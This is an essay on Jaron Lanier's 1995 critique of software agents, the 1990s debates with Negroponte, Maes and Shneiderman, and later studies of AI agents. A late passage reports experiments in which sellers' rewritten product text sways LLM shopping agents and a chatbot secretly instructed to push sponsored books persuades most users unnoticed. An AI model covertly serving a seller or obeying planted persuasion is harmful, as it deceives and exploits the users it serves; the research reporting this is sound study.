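# Jaron Lanier's "Agents of Alienation" and the early critique of software agents

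## The 1995 essay, the software it attacked and the first reactions

"Agents of Alienation" is a 1995 essay by the American computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier about software agents, programs that learn a user's wishes, or take them as instructions, and then act for the user without step-by-step commands. Companies and magazines then promoted such programs as "intelligent agents", and many people in computing expected them to become the normal way to use the internet. Lanier called the idea "both wrong and evil". He argued that it was evil because people diminish themselves to suit the program, and wrong because treating a program as a clever assistant muddles the feedback designers need to build good software.

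Lanier was 35 and already famous for his work in virtual reality. He had co-founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles and gloves, and in Edge's *Digerati* (1996), a book of profiles, the literary agent John Brockman introduces him as the field's best-known pioneer. By the summer of 1996 he held visiting posts at Columbia University and New York University, as Corey Powell of *Scientific American* noted in *Interview with Jaron Lanier*. In Brockman's book, the technology analyst Esther Dyson says she often finds him "too far out" but loves arguing with him, and the reporter John Markoff credits him with interesting ideas that he seemed unable to turn into a business.

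Lanier told Brockman that people should treat computers as "fancy telephones" whose purpose is to connect human beings. His attack on agents follows from that position. Because he was famous for building virtual worlds, many people assumed he thought a simulated world could one day have the same standing as the physical one, but he told Brockman he didn't. Readers of *Wired*, the magazine most identified with 1990s digital optimism, counted him as one of their own.

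### What agents promised

Lanier accepted that people with a whole world of information on demand needed a way to find the few things worth having, which was the problem agents were meant to solve. The answer he called "official" was a program that would get to know you by spending time with you and then give you a custom morning newspaper.

The best-known advocate of that answer was Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab and a *Wired* columnist, who according to Lanier had called agents the "unequivocal" future of computing. In his 1995 column "Double Agents", excerpted in Elon University's database of 1990s internet predictions, Negroponte expected people who browsed the net themselves to become about as rare as library users, because agents would browse for most of the population. In his book *Being Digital*, also excerpted there, he compared the user to an army commander sending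 out a scout, and said that agents would dispatch other agents.

Pattie Maes, who built agents at the same laboratory, gave more modest examples. In an interview with Edge, Brockman's online magazine, she described software that runs continuously in the background and handles one small task. The simplest kind does only what its programmer specified, such as tracking the milk in the refrigerator and reminding the owner to buy more when near the supermarket. A second kind looks for patterns. If a reader opens every article about Apple, the agent offers to highlight such articles in future. A third kind has no knowledge of its subject. Visitors to Boston Eats, a restaurant site, named restaurants they liked, and the software recommended the favourites of other visitors with similar answers.

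The second and third kinds depend on a user profile, the model of a person's tastes and habits that an agent stores and acts on. The agent can build the profile by watching what the person does or by asking for ratings. Lanier thought any such profile would be a cartoon, and that a person who saw the world through it would see a cartoon world. In his example, an agent files someone's interest in Balinese ritual under "travel" and therefore gives them a travel game show. Negroponte worried instead that a profile could be too good. In a 1994 *Wired* essay that Elon University excerpts, he pointed out that butlers and maids had testified against their employers often enough, and that the most trusted agents by definition know the most about us.

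Maes also argued for agents on the grounds that ordinary software was too hard for untrained people to use. In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, she took the video recorder blinking 12:00 in living rooms around the world as a sign that millions of them could not work the machines they owned. She told *Wired* the same year, in a passage preserved by Elon University, that agents were "the only solution" to the complexity of the online world and that she didn't expect better interfaces to be enough. Lanier believed almost exactly the opposite, calling agents the work of lazy programmers and making good interfaces the hard and necessary job.

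Very few agent products existed. Lanier names two that had shipped and were billed as having some agent ability. Microsoft Bob, a program for home computers, replaced the usual screen with the rooms of a cartoon house and supplied animated characters as guides. Lanier found it "offensively paternal". Apple's Newton, a handheld computer operated with a stylus, tried to turn scribbled notes like "Call Mom!" into database entries. He also mentions AT&T's "You Will" commercials, which advertised services that customers could not yet buy.

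Researchers in the field had trouble defining an agent. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, surveyed how other researchers used the word and listed several driving metaphors, including a taxi driver and a backseat driver who makes suggestions at every turn. Foner, in *What's an Agent, Anyway?*, complained that companies were marketing products as agent-based when they were "manifestly no such thing", and said the easy explanation was fashion. The label covered both Bob's talking characters and Maes's recommendation software, most of which had no face or personality. Lanier's argument is meant to apply to both, which is difficult because they differ so much.

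Software agents hardly existed in 1995, but Lanier argues that their scarcity doesn't matter because agents exist "primarily in the minds of expectant beholders anyway", and do their damage there. In his view, nothing inside the machine separates an agent from an ordinary program that filters or sorts. He thinks the difference is that the user credits an agent with intelligence and stops taking responsibility for what it does. Someone told by an advertisement that a gadget is smart can therefore start deferring to it, however feeble it is. The scarcity of agents did leave Lanier with very few examples, and his evidence consists of inviting readers to find a Newton owner and watch closely.

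Lanier listed some practical complaints. Advertisers would learn to bribe or hack the agents that stood between them and customers. Because agents are small programs, they would resemble each other far more than people do, and would narrow the variety of what people saw. He also predicted an overdose of kitsch. But he went through these complaints quickly, "to get them out of the way", because a believer can always answer them by imagining a better agent.

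Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour by simulating it, also call the software elements in their closed experiments "agents". Lanier did not criticise this use of the word. People don't rely on these elements to make choices for them, and he restricted his attack to autonomous programs that people deal with "in consequential ways".

### Where the essay appeared

Lanier tried out the argument in lectures and on the web before it reached print, and then added a final part about how people had responded. According to *Some selections from Jaron's Writings*, an annotated list on his website, the web version appeared in the online magazine of Voyager, a multimedia publisher, and the paper version in *interactions*, an Association for Computing Machinery magazine for interface designers. dblp's *Interactions, Volume 2* lists the essay on pages 66 to 72 of the July 1995 issue,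 just after Karen Frenkel's interview "A conversation with Jaron Lanier" on pages 46 to 63. The January issue had already included a column on user interface agents by Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who became the main academic advocate of leaving users in direct control.

Lanier also brought the argument to a different readership in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where he was answering Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. Michie's article "Consciousness as an engineering issue" ends by predicting that the distinction between human and machine consciousness will blur once intelligent computer systems join human workgroups. Michie also remarked on the growing commercial use of agents. According to the abstract, Lanier replied that agents would devalue human intelligence and creativity and shrink the role of conscious experience, and that philosophers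 should therefore stop treating the mind-body problem as purely academic, since it bears on how engineers design computer systems. Both men expected that working alongside such software would change where people draw the line between themselves and machines, but Lanier thought people would be worse off as a result.

*Wired* itself took the longest to persuade. It ran a shorter piece, "My Problem with Agents", only "after years of lobbying", as Lanier puts it in his list. The piece mentions the search engine AltaVista, which opened in December 1995, so it appeared at least some months after the *interactions* version. "My Problem with Agents" leaves out the philosophy and spends more time on money and power. Lanier predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies", which would learn how agents work inside and design their wares to attract them, as flowers attract bees.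 Ordinary people without that knowledge would attract no agents and become invisible. He also disputed a claim he attributed to both Negroponte and Maes, that agents would be a social equalizer because they would give everyone the kind of staff that only the rich could afford. He replied that truly disadvantaged people need food and shelter before they need more net tools.

Lanier and Maes then debated each other in "Brain Tennis", a feature on *Wired*'s website HotWired. By the time Brockman interviewed her for Edge, Maes associated this line of criticism so closely with Lanier that she brought him up unprompted. When she offered to anticipate all his comments, Brockman asked whether she meant to debate an empty chair.

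### The first reactions

Most of what is known about the essay's early reception comes from Lanier. In the part he added later, he describes an "extraordinary, sharply divided response". He writes that hundreds of people came up to him after his talks to say that he had changed how they thought about computers, or had put into words an unease they already felt. A "fiery contingent" thought him dangerously wrong. Others decided that he was only complaining that agents weren't good enough yet. This last group infuriated him, because he meant to reject all agents, good or bad, on the grounds that agents don't exist.

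This is Lanier's own account of his audiences, and speakers mostly hear from the people who approach them afterwards. He explains the hostility by saying that many in computing hoped to live forever by copying themselves onto a computer tape, but this is a guess about their motives, and he offers no evidence for it. He was also partly responsible for the misunderstanding that annoyed him so much. The essay's opening pages bring up Microsoft Bob and list practical defects, so a reader could reasonably think the defects were his main point.

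Lanier counts Negroponte among the fiery contingent. By Lanier's account, Negroponte said it was "irresponsible" to present the argument in public "because it could mislead people". Lanier is the only source for the remark, but it would fit what Negroponte was publishing. Negroponte was enthusiastic about agents but saw dangers in them. In "Double Agents", as Elon University excerpts it, he wrote that agents must be tamper-proof, coined "agent-napping" for their theft, and foresaw courts agonizing over whether an agent could testify against its owner. Better security or a new law might deal with all of those dangers, but not with Lanier's complaint, which is about what the owner comes to believe.

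On 10 September 1995, a reader signing as Nesta Stubbs recommended Lanier's paper on the online discussion group alt.cyberpunk. Stubbs (1995) had several friends who had bought handheld organizers like the Newton and spent "grueling months" rearranging their lives to make the devices look useful, forcing themselves to enter addresses that would have been more convenient to keep in a paper notepad. This is very close to what Lanier predicted, but the friends eventually gave up and stopped using the organizers. If people abandon a device when adapting to it becomes too tiresome, the damage may be temporary, at least where they notice the effort. Stubbs was writing an agent at the time and now wondered whether working on an interface would be a better use of the hours, but also had some praise for WebHound, an MIT program that recommended web pages from users' ratings, and found about one in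 three of its suggestions interesting.

Three years later, the media critic Douglas Rushkoff expressed a similar unease in *Hello soul-suckers*, a newspaper column from May 1998. Rushkoff (1998) starts from Marshall McLuhan's remark that on the telephone it is the caller who gets sent. Rushkoff thought that a person who sends out an agent sends a piece of the self, and he compared the feeling to the belief that a photograph steals the sitter's soul. He does not mention Lanier, so the column is a parallel rather than a reply. His example is the movie guide of Firefly, the company that sold the recommendation software developed by Maes's group, and he credits it with learning a person's taste so well that it anticipates that taste better than the person could. Rushkoff feared that an agent's portrait of a person would be accurate, whereas Lanier feared that it would be crude and that people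 would grow to resemble it. In May Rushkoff called agents "vapourware", the industry's word for products that exist only as announcements. The wording was "hyped-up software" when the column ran again in August as *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities*.

The most searching early response came from Warren Sack, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, Negroponte's own institution. In *Artificial Human Nature*, published in the journal *Design Issues* in 1997, Sack used the quarrel in *interactions* as his main example. Lanier had presented the dispute as a humanist fantasy against a materialist one. Sack replied that Negroponte was a humanist too, and quoted his phrase from the 1980s, "the goal of humanism through machines". In Sack's account, the two disagreed about what makes people human. Negroponte's side thought it was mainly reason, which a machine might share to some degree, while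 Lanier thought it was something closer to spirit or feeling. Sack placed Lanier in the "romantic reaction" to computers, a term he borrowed from the sociologist Sherry Turkle.

Sack finds the same pattern in a dispute of the 1970s. Joseph Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by answering typed sentences with encouragement to go on, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped computers would one day provide real therapy. Weizenbaum called the proposal immoral, whether or not it was technically feasible. Lanier's objection has the same form, since no improvement in agents would satisfy him. Sack credits Weizenbaum and Lanier with asking what people ought to build, when most critics of artificial intelligence argued about what machines could never do.

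He criticizes romantics for taking human nature as obvious and fixed, which leaves them with no means of describing how technology changes people. About half of this criticism seems right when applied to Lanier. Lanier's essay does address the effect of software on people, since its central claim is that they reshape themselves around it, and he says outright that human beings are "always a step ahead of our best interpretations". But he also says that agents turn people into "lesser beings", a judgment that requires a standard. Someone who learns to write notes that a Newton can read has certainly changed. To call that person diminished, Lanier has to know something about what people were before, or could have become, and on his own account no theory can provide that knowledge.

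## Using a tool or delegating to an agent

For Lanier, a program is an agent only when its user has given up responsibility for "understanding and editing what it does". The same program could therefore be an agent for one member of a family and an ordinary tool for another.

In his *Wired* piece, Lanier gives the example of looking for music. You can write a query for AltaVista yourself, or you can let a program study what you have been listening to and write the query for you. Either way, the search engine receives words and returns a list, and the words might even be the same. If the list is bad and you typed the words yourself, you can change one and try again, and after a few attempts you know more about searching. If the program chose them, you can't tell whether it misjudged your taste or there was nothing better to find.

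Lanier calls agents wrong as well as evil because, he argues, users can judge a tool but give an agent slack. He writes in *Wired* that a program that counts as autonomous has the right to be quirky, so its maker can skip the hard work on the interface. His model of that work was the Macintosh, which in his view did nothing that other computers couldn't do, but made those things clear. He blamed lazy programmers, but even a hard-working designer will get fewer useful complaints if users put bad results down to the program's personality.

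Lanier himself raised the obvious remedy of letting users see and edit the profile that an agent keeps of them. He said this would satisfy him, but he thought it would also "murder" the agent. Users who can read and correct the profile are running an editor/filter program instead of handing over choices to something they don't understand. On this view there is no such thing as a good agent, because any change that would make one acceptable would turn it into something other than an agent.

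### Shneiderman and Maes in 1997

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated agents twice in 1997, at a January conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The magazine *interactions*, which had printed Lanier's essay, published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, takes small reversible steps and sees the result within a tenth of a second. His main example was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as coloured dots on a chart, with the year along the bottom and popularity in video rentals up the side. The user could drag a slider to remove films that were too long, press a button to keep only dramas, and zoom in on recent hits. Once fewer than 25 films remained,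 their titles appeared, and the user could click one to see its details.

Shneiderman had a better argument in a second display, which plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on their treatment. Some odd yellow lines looked like a bug in the program but turned out to be a group of youths from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge. Nobody had thought to look for drug busts, and he doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might spot.

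He kept returning to responsibility. People who can predict what a program will do can answer for the result, and he complained that agent designers rarely let users monitor an agent or see what it had concluded about them. He developed this point in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a conference paper that cites Lanier's essay. Pilots switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they can't predict, he wrote, and users quickly come to distrust software that guesses their intentions and is occasionally wrong. He wanted more elaborate control panels instead, modelled on a car's cruise control. He was right to complain in the paper that there was little evidence that user models work, but his own evidence didn't test agents. His lab had found that people searched faster with displays like FilmFinder than with typed questions in ordinary English.

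Maes replied that FilmFinder suited a well-structured database and a trained user, and that most people would soon have neither. The web had no fixed structure to plot on a chart and changed every day. People also had more to keep track of than they had time for, and overloaded people delegate in every other part of life. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. She granted that she would never learn about engines that way, and didn't mind. She also limited her claim to tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

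Pattie Maes denied that anyone had to choose between using a tool and delegating to an agent. She said an agent works alongside an application's interface and can't replace it, and proposed adding one to FilmFinder to highlight the parts of the chart a user might like. She also said users had to understand what the agent did and be able to take back control or bypass it. Shneiderman was delighted, and said her slide on understanding and control could have been his own. He contrasted this "new Pattie" with the old one, who had written of agents as living entities with animated faces. He liked Firefly, her company's recommendation site, but said that when he searched it for agents, he found only that the company used to be called Agents, Inc. He conceded "half a point," agreeing that clever adaptive methods were fine below the surface, as in a car engine, provided that what the user saw stayed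 predictable. Maes answered that the most successful agents were invisible to users.

Lanier would probably have counted all this as a surrender by Maes, because by his definition a program that the user understands and controls is not an agent. But another of her examples is awkward for him. Kasbah was a marketplace at MIT where people gave programs their second-hand goods to sell. A student with a U2 album could tell the program to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and hold firm until the end of a two-month deadline. The student knew the rules, having written them, and could then forget about the album while the program bargained. Lanier has to classify Kasbah as an editor/filter program, a name that poorly describes a program that sells things while its user is away. Visible rules remove the user's ignorance, which Lanier builds into the meaning of autonomy, but they don't stop a program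 from acting unattended, which is what Maes meant by the word.

Firefly is a harder case for Maes. Its suggestions depended on other people's ratings, so a user could correct her own ratings and still not know why Firefly had suggested a particular film. In her 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University excerpts, Maes described a partial solution for agents that learn. The user could mark a rule as soft, which let the agent override it based on what it had learned, or as hard, which prevented this. A hard rule is the kind of edit Lanier wanted, but everything the agent has learned outside those rules stays obscure. Her agents therefore only partly escape his dilemma unless the user writes the rules.

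Lanier's own example also fails his standard, because someone who types a query into AltaVista doesn't know how it ranks the results. Shneiderman's engine suggests a more reasonable test, which is whether people can predict what a program will do and correct it when it goes wrong. Some agents pass this test, and some plain search tools fail it. Shneiderman's own camera failed it at CHI, where Maes teased him that its autofocus was a sort of agent. A colleague was photographing the debate with the camera, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the colleague didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame.

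The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, traced the problem with agents to what people want from them. She compared the ideal agent to Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's valet, who knows what his employer needs better than the employer does. People want such a servant to be autonomous and also "just what we want", to surprise but never displease them. Henry Lieberman, who built agents in Maes's laboratory, had written that an assistant who needs constant instruction and supervision isn't much help. Suchman replied, drawing on management theory, that the more freedom an assistant has to pursue its own aims, the less an employer can rely on it. Showing users the profile doesn't remove this tension. Kasbah avoids it by giving the program very little discretion, but that also limits what people can delegate to it.

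### Who else the agent might serve

An agent with some discretion can end up serving someone other than its user, and Lanier feared that advertisers would take advantage of this. He also thought that an agent's cartoon version of a person would reinforce itself, because the person would see only what the agent selected to fit it.

Maes took the last worry seriously and called it tunnel vision. In her Edge interview she described a personalized newspaper that her group had built in two versions. One selected articles for the reader, and the other kept the whole newspaper but highlighted articles the reader might want, so the reader could still discover others by chance. This is a good answer for a newspaper but a less convincing one for the web, because Maes's own case for agents was that the web had grown too big for anyone to look through, and a reader can't skim all the unhighlighted parts.

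Her answer to commercial abuse was that users should own their profiles. Firefly and Netscape, later joined by Microsoft, had proposed a standard under which the browser would store the profile and each website would have to request the parts it wanted. Brockman, who was interviewing her, thought it naive to expect companies to comply. Even if they had, the standard would only have controlled who could read the profile. A seller could still sway an agent without seeing the profile, by changing the pages the agent reads.

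The company that runs an agent can also steer its users, as Brown and Duguid pointed out with two cases in *The Social Life of Information*. Amazon's book recommendations felt like those of a friendly local shop, until it emerged that publishers had paid for some of them. SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, was supposed to find all available flights but subtly favoured American's own. Brown and Duguid asked how users could know that their agent had not become a "double agent", and added that a corrupt agent looks much like an inept one from the outside. When customers complained that Amazon's search for out-of-print books often missed the cheapest copy, nobody could tell whether the cause was corruption or ineptitude. SABRE counts against Lanier's sharp contrast between agents and tools, because its users were searching for flights, much as Lanier's music lover searches AltaVista,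 and were still misled.

Maes co-wrote *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tested shopping agents built on 17 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a mock online shop. Each agent saw two similar products and had to put the better one in the cart. In some trials, one product had an extra line of text, for example that it was a best seller. The researchers ran over 80,000 trials and had 30 people make 50 choices each among the same products.

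A higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points for most of the models, and by 5 points for the people. The extra line raised it by 37 points for the model Claude Sonnet 4 and by about 10 for the people. On the products that the people also saw, the extra line moved nine of the 17 models less than it moved the people, so Cherep and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that agents are more easily swayed than people on every dimension they measured. The effect grew when the two products had the same price and rating, up to 62 points for GPT-4o, but no people took that version of the test.

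Telling the agent what the user cared about made a large difference. When the instructions said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the extra line lost nearly all its effect. Users can read and change such an instruction, which gives some support to Lanier's preference for editing. But it was a crude control, because agents given one preference tended to ignore everything else.

Instructions did much less to offset the effect of page layout. In another mock shop, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner, where the model chose it 4.5% of the time. Telling agents to ignore position barely helped. A "sponsored" tag slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen, while the shop's own "overall pick" badge raised a 10% chance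 to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Whoever arranges the page and awards the badges therefore has a lot of influence over what agents buy, much as American Airlines had influence over bookings through SABRE.

The same experiment included a test close to Lanier's "counter-agent agencies", in which a second AI model rewrote one seller's product description to appeal to the shopping agent. About three quarters of the rewrites had no measurable effect, but a few raised the seller's market share by more than 15 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures the value of a single promotional sentence by raising the product's price until agents choose it only half the time. Six versions of the sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Lanier was right that there would be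 money in appealing to agents, though the returns so far are erratic, and a model update can change which products agents choose.

In those tests, sellers tried to influence an agent that was supposed to serve the buyer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested an assistant that secretly served the seller. The researchers had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22% of people picked one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the figure was 27%, not a significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61%, and fewer than a quarter of those people reported noticing any bias. Clear labels and a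 warning lowered the figure only to 56%.

Replacing search with conversation therefore did little harm by itself, and most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The advertisers Lanier described had to bribe or hack an agent, but a company that runs its own assistant can simply tell it what to sell. An agent could also work in the buyer's favour. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared an agent's choice of Amazon sellers with the default seller picked by Amazon's algorithm, and concluded that agents designed around the user could counter the platform's choice.

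Maes still believes in agents but now sounds more like her old opponents. In a 2025 *Wired* interview with Rogers, *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she called the engineers building them "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She said agents are still easy to trick and people trust their answers when they shouldn't. In 1997 she had limited her case for agents to tasks where mistakes do little harm, but the new agents also spend money.

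### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also favored tools over agents, but for safety. He was criticizing a research group that feared a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals at humanity's expense. He suggested that builders could avoid much of the danger by making "tool AI", which works out a good plan and displays it but doesn't carry it out. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to you.

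Karnofsky and Lanier draw the line between tools and agents in different places. By Lanier's definition, a driver who follows every turn without looking at the map has made Google Maps into an agent, even though it doesn't control the car. A powerful program that acts in the world under rules its owner understands would be a tool for Lanier, but it could still be what Karnofsky was worried about.

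The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that tool AI would probably not last. Competition favours agents because a system that has to wait for a human to approve each step is slower than one that acts on its own. Agents should also become more capable, because a system that can choose its own experiments and decide what to compute next learns more efficiently. If he is right, laziness is a poor explanation of why people build agents. But his argument doesn't answer Lanier's moral objection, since an agent can outperform a tool and still be bad for the person who relies on it.

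Margaret Mitchell and colleagues come closer to Lanier in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they give most weight to safety. Lanier also objected to users giving up control, but he thought that giving it up did the damage, whatever the program did next. Mitchell and colleagues worry about the program's later actions, so they can accept agents that remain under human control, which Lanier would not call agents.

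## How people reduce themselves to suit a program

Bribed agents and crude profiles were side issues for Lanier. He called agents evil because they "make people redefine themselves into lesser beings". He described this happening in five steps and offered owners of Apple's Newton as an example, though he never took a Newton owner through the steps one at a time. It might go like this:

1. A woman buys a Newton because she has heard that it is smart. When it misreads her handwriting, she blames her handwriting.
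2. She begins to think of the Newton as an assistant who is getting to know her.
3. Since the machine now seems a little like a person, she begins to think of herself as a little like the machine, with tasks to store and carry out.
4. The Newton can make a database entry out of "Call Mom!" but not out of a vague worry about her mother. She writes down the calls, stops writing down the worries, and doesn't notice that anything has gone.
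5. The software uses her entries to build a model of her, and she drifts into the habits that the model handles best.

Readers have to imagine the fifth step to some extent, because Lanier doesn't say that the Newton kept much of a profile. He thought any computer could take people through the first four steps, and that an agent made things much worse by trying to represent its user. He wrote that with ordinary software only a person's creative work suffers, but with an agent "the person himself is compromised".

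Apart from the word "lesser", which is a value judgment, these are claims about cause and effect. Experiments could refute them, but Lanier cites none.

### Deference and the teddy bear

Deference is the easiest step to test. A researcher could give two groups the same program, tell only one group that it is smart, and see whether that group checks the program's work less. If both groups check equally, the label doesn't have the effect Lanier describes. He relied on his own observations, such as that novices blame themselves when a computer is hard to use, and that computers work best for people who treat them as opponents.

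Pat Pataranutaporn, who works with Pattie Maes at MIT, described an experiment of roughly this kind in *Echo Chambers of One*, a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. His team told some people that a chatbot cared about them, others that it was manipulative and wanted to sell them a subscription, and the rest that it was only computer code. All of them used the same model, but they talked to it differently depending on what they had heard. It answered them differently as a result, which could confirm what they already believed.

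Lanier makes much the same point in his second step, where he calls projected autonomy a "self-fulfilling prophecy", familiar to anyone who has owned a teddy bear. A teddy bear stays the same whatever the child believes, and Lanier insists that an agent differs from an ordinary program only in the user's mind. But with a modern chatbot, the user's belief also changes how the program behaves.

Deference probably has causes besides the label. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* is a news report on University of Pennsylvania research into people who accept an AI's authoritative-sounding answers instead of reasoning for themselves. The researchers also studied how time pressure and outside incentives affect whether people do this. If these matter, people may defer less when they have the time and a reason to check. Ben Shneiderman expected users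 to quickly lose trust in software that guesses wrong, which would stop Lanier's process at the first step.

The second step would fail if people deferred to programs without ever treating them as persons. Many people defer to calculators in this way, so Lanier needs a further reason to think that deference usually leads to the rest.

### The "psychological algebra"

The third step is the weakest in Lanier's argument, and he gives it only one sentence and no evidence. He writes that someone who thinks of the computer as being like a person starts, by "unavoidable psychological algebra", to think of himself as being like the computer.

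In algebra, if A equals B then B equals A, but people don't judge likeness that way. In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people would more readily say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. Likewise, a child who talks to a teddy bear doesn't obviously come to think of herself as a toy. Lanier might reply that she does identify with the bear but comes to no harm, because a bear, unlike a computer, isn't "made of ideas". Researchers could test whether software agents change how people see themselves by asking people to describe themselves before and after several months with a software assistant, and comparing them with people who had used the same software without the assistant's personality. If the first group didn't come to describe themselves in more machine-like terms, it would be wrong to infer that people who see a computer as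 like a person also come to see themselves as like a computer.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested a similar idea in five main studies and three supplementary ones. When a robot or program seemed able to understand and express emotions, participants thought it had more of a mind, but they also saw other people as less human and were more willing to support inconsiderate treatment of employees. Kim and McGill suggest that people start to group the machine with human beings. Because they still think it has less of a mind than a person, their view of people in general falls closer to their view of the machine.

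That is a kind of algebra, but participants were judging other people, not themselves. The effect also depended on the machine's apparent emotional abilities. It weakened when the machine seemed merely clever and reversed when the machine had abilities no human has. The Newton was clever at best, so these results apply much better to present-day chatbots than to the products Lanier attacked.

Kim and McGill cite earlier research on how people see themselves. People who feel that they own a product tend to judge themselves as sharing its traits, which fits Lanier's Newton owner. But comparison can also make people see themselves as less like the thing they are comparing themselves with. In another study, people rated themselves as more athletic after thinking about the racing driver Niki Lauda and less athletic after thinking about Michael Jordan. Some users may well come to see themselves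 as like their devices, but these findings don't show that this is "unavoidable".

The clearest examples of people reducing themselves to suit a program come from those who wrote about agents for a living. Brown and Duguid noticed that the industry gave programs human names and job titles, and that some definitions made humans sound like programs. One definition put people, animals, robots and software in a single class of "goal pursuing agents". Under this description, an individual chooses and bargains alone by processing information, and software might do both equally well.

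Brown and Duguid thought this hid what is social about them. People only occasionally negotiate over a price, but they constantly negotiate over behaviour, such as whose turn it is to speak. They mostly do it without noticing, and this maintains the trust that other dealings depend on. The programs that sold second-hand goods in Kasbah, the MIT marketplace, bargained only over money, so anyone who took Kasbah as a model of bargaining would miss most of what people do. Still, this is evidence only about how engineers write, since a researcher can use a definition at work without applying it to his own relationships.

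### Keeping to the program's categories

Lanier illustrates the fourth step with "music becomes MIDI" and "art becomes Postscript". MIDI is a standard for sending musical notes between electronic instruments and computers. Lanier explains in his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that Dave Smith designed it from the point of view of a keyboard player, for whom a note is a key going down and coming up again. MIDI therefore can't properly describe the sliding, curving notes of a singer or a saxophonist. But so much equipment came to depend on it that replacing it became almost impossible, which Lanier calls lock-in.

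This is a better argument than the one Lanier made in 1995, because it doesn't require anyone to identify with a computer. A musician can know exactly what MIDI leaves out and still have to use it. The newer argument also gives up the claim that people don't realize what they have lost. The friends whom Nesta Stubbs described in 1995 noticed the effort of rearranging their lives around handheld organizers, and they eventually stopped. If most people either notice and object, or go on doing things that the program can't represent, the fourth step fails as Lanier stated it.

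Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, measured how closely people follow a program's suggestions. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. A little over half, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from the language model GPT-4o as they typed.

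The researchers scored how similar the pieces were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Indian and American pieces on the same topic averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, and the Indian writers moved further towards the Americans' usual style than the Americans did towards theirs. A program trained to guess the writer's country from a leave email was right for 83% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while another who had suggestions wrote about a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

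Much of this convergence was mechanical, though it looks like the fourth step. The suggestions supplied about half of the text in the Indian writers' pieces and 42% in the Americans'. Two people who copy from the same source will write similar things whatever they think of themselves, and the experiment didn't examine how anyone wrote afterwards. The Indian writers also resisted. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a public figure was almost always a Westerner, and none of the Indian writers ended up writing about the first person suggested. Their writing became more like other people's, but their vocabulary became more varied with AI, reaching the American level, so it is harder to say that their writing became worse.

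### Fitting a profile, and pretending to

Lanier's best example of the fifth step is about credit ratings, not agents. He remarked in *Wired* that many people already arrange their lives to suit the "crude databases" behind their ratings, and asked readers to imagine the same influence on their taste in books, surgeons and blind dates.

The comparison is persuasive, but it undermines the steps that lead up to it. A borrower who keeps an old credit card open to improve her score does so because she wants a mortgage, not because she has mistaken the formula for a person or herself for a formula. If rewards alone can make people fit a profile, such behaviour should be more common than Lanier's five steps suggest, but it also reveals much less about how people see themselves.

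*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People presented themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI was assessing them than when they thought a human was. One study asked people to rate how analytically they approached tasks, on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. These differences are small, but they could determine who gets a job. With a cutoff of 6, 27% of the participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

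Most of this looks like strategy. Participants believed that an AI would value analysis over feeling, and when the researchers asked them to consider that it might be good at the opposite, the effect disappeared. When asked for a reason why the algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition, participants ranked their analytical qualities even lower than they did for a human. In the study with the seven-point scale, 1,138 people came back at least four days later, and those who moved from an AI assessor to a human one described themselves as less analytical again. A changed self-image shouldn't switch back just because the assessor changed. But a few minutes with an imagined assessor can't rule out the slower change over years that Lanier was predicting.

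Lanier did anticipate one part of the result. He had said that agents exist mainly in the minds of people who expect them. Participants knew almost nothing about how the AI would judge them, so they were adapting to a machine they had largely imagined.

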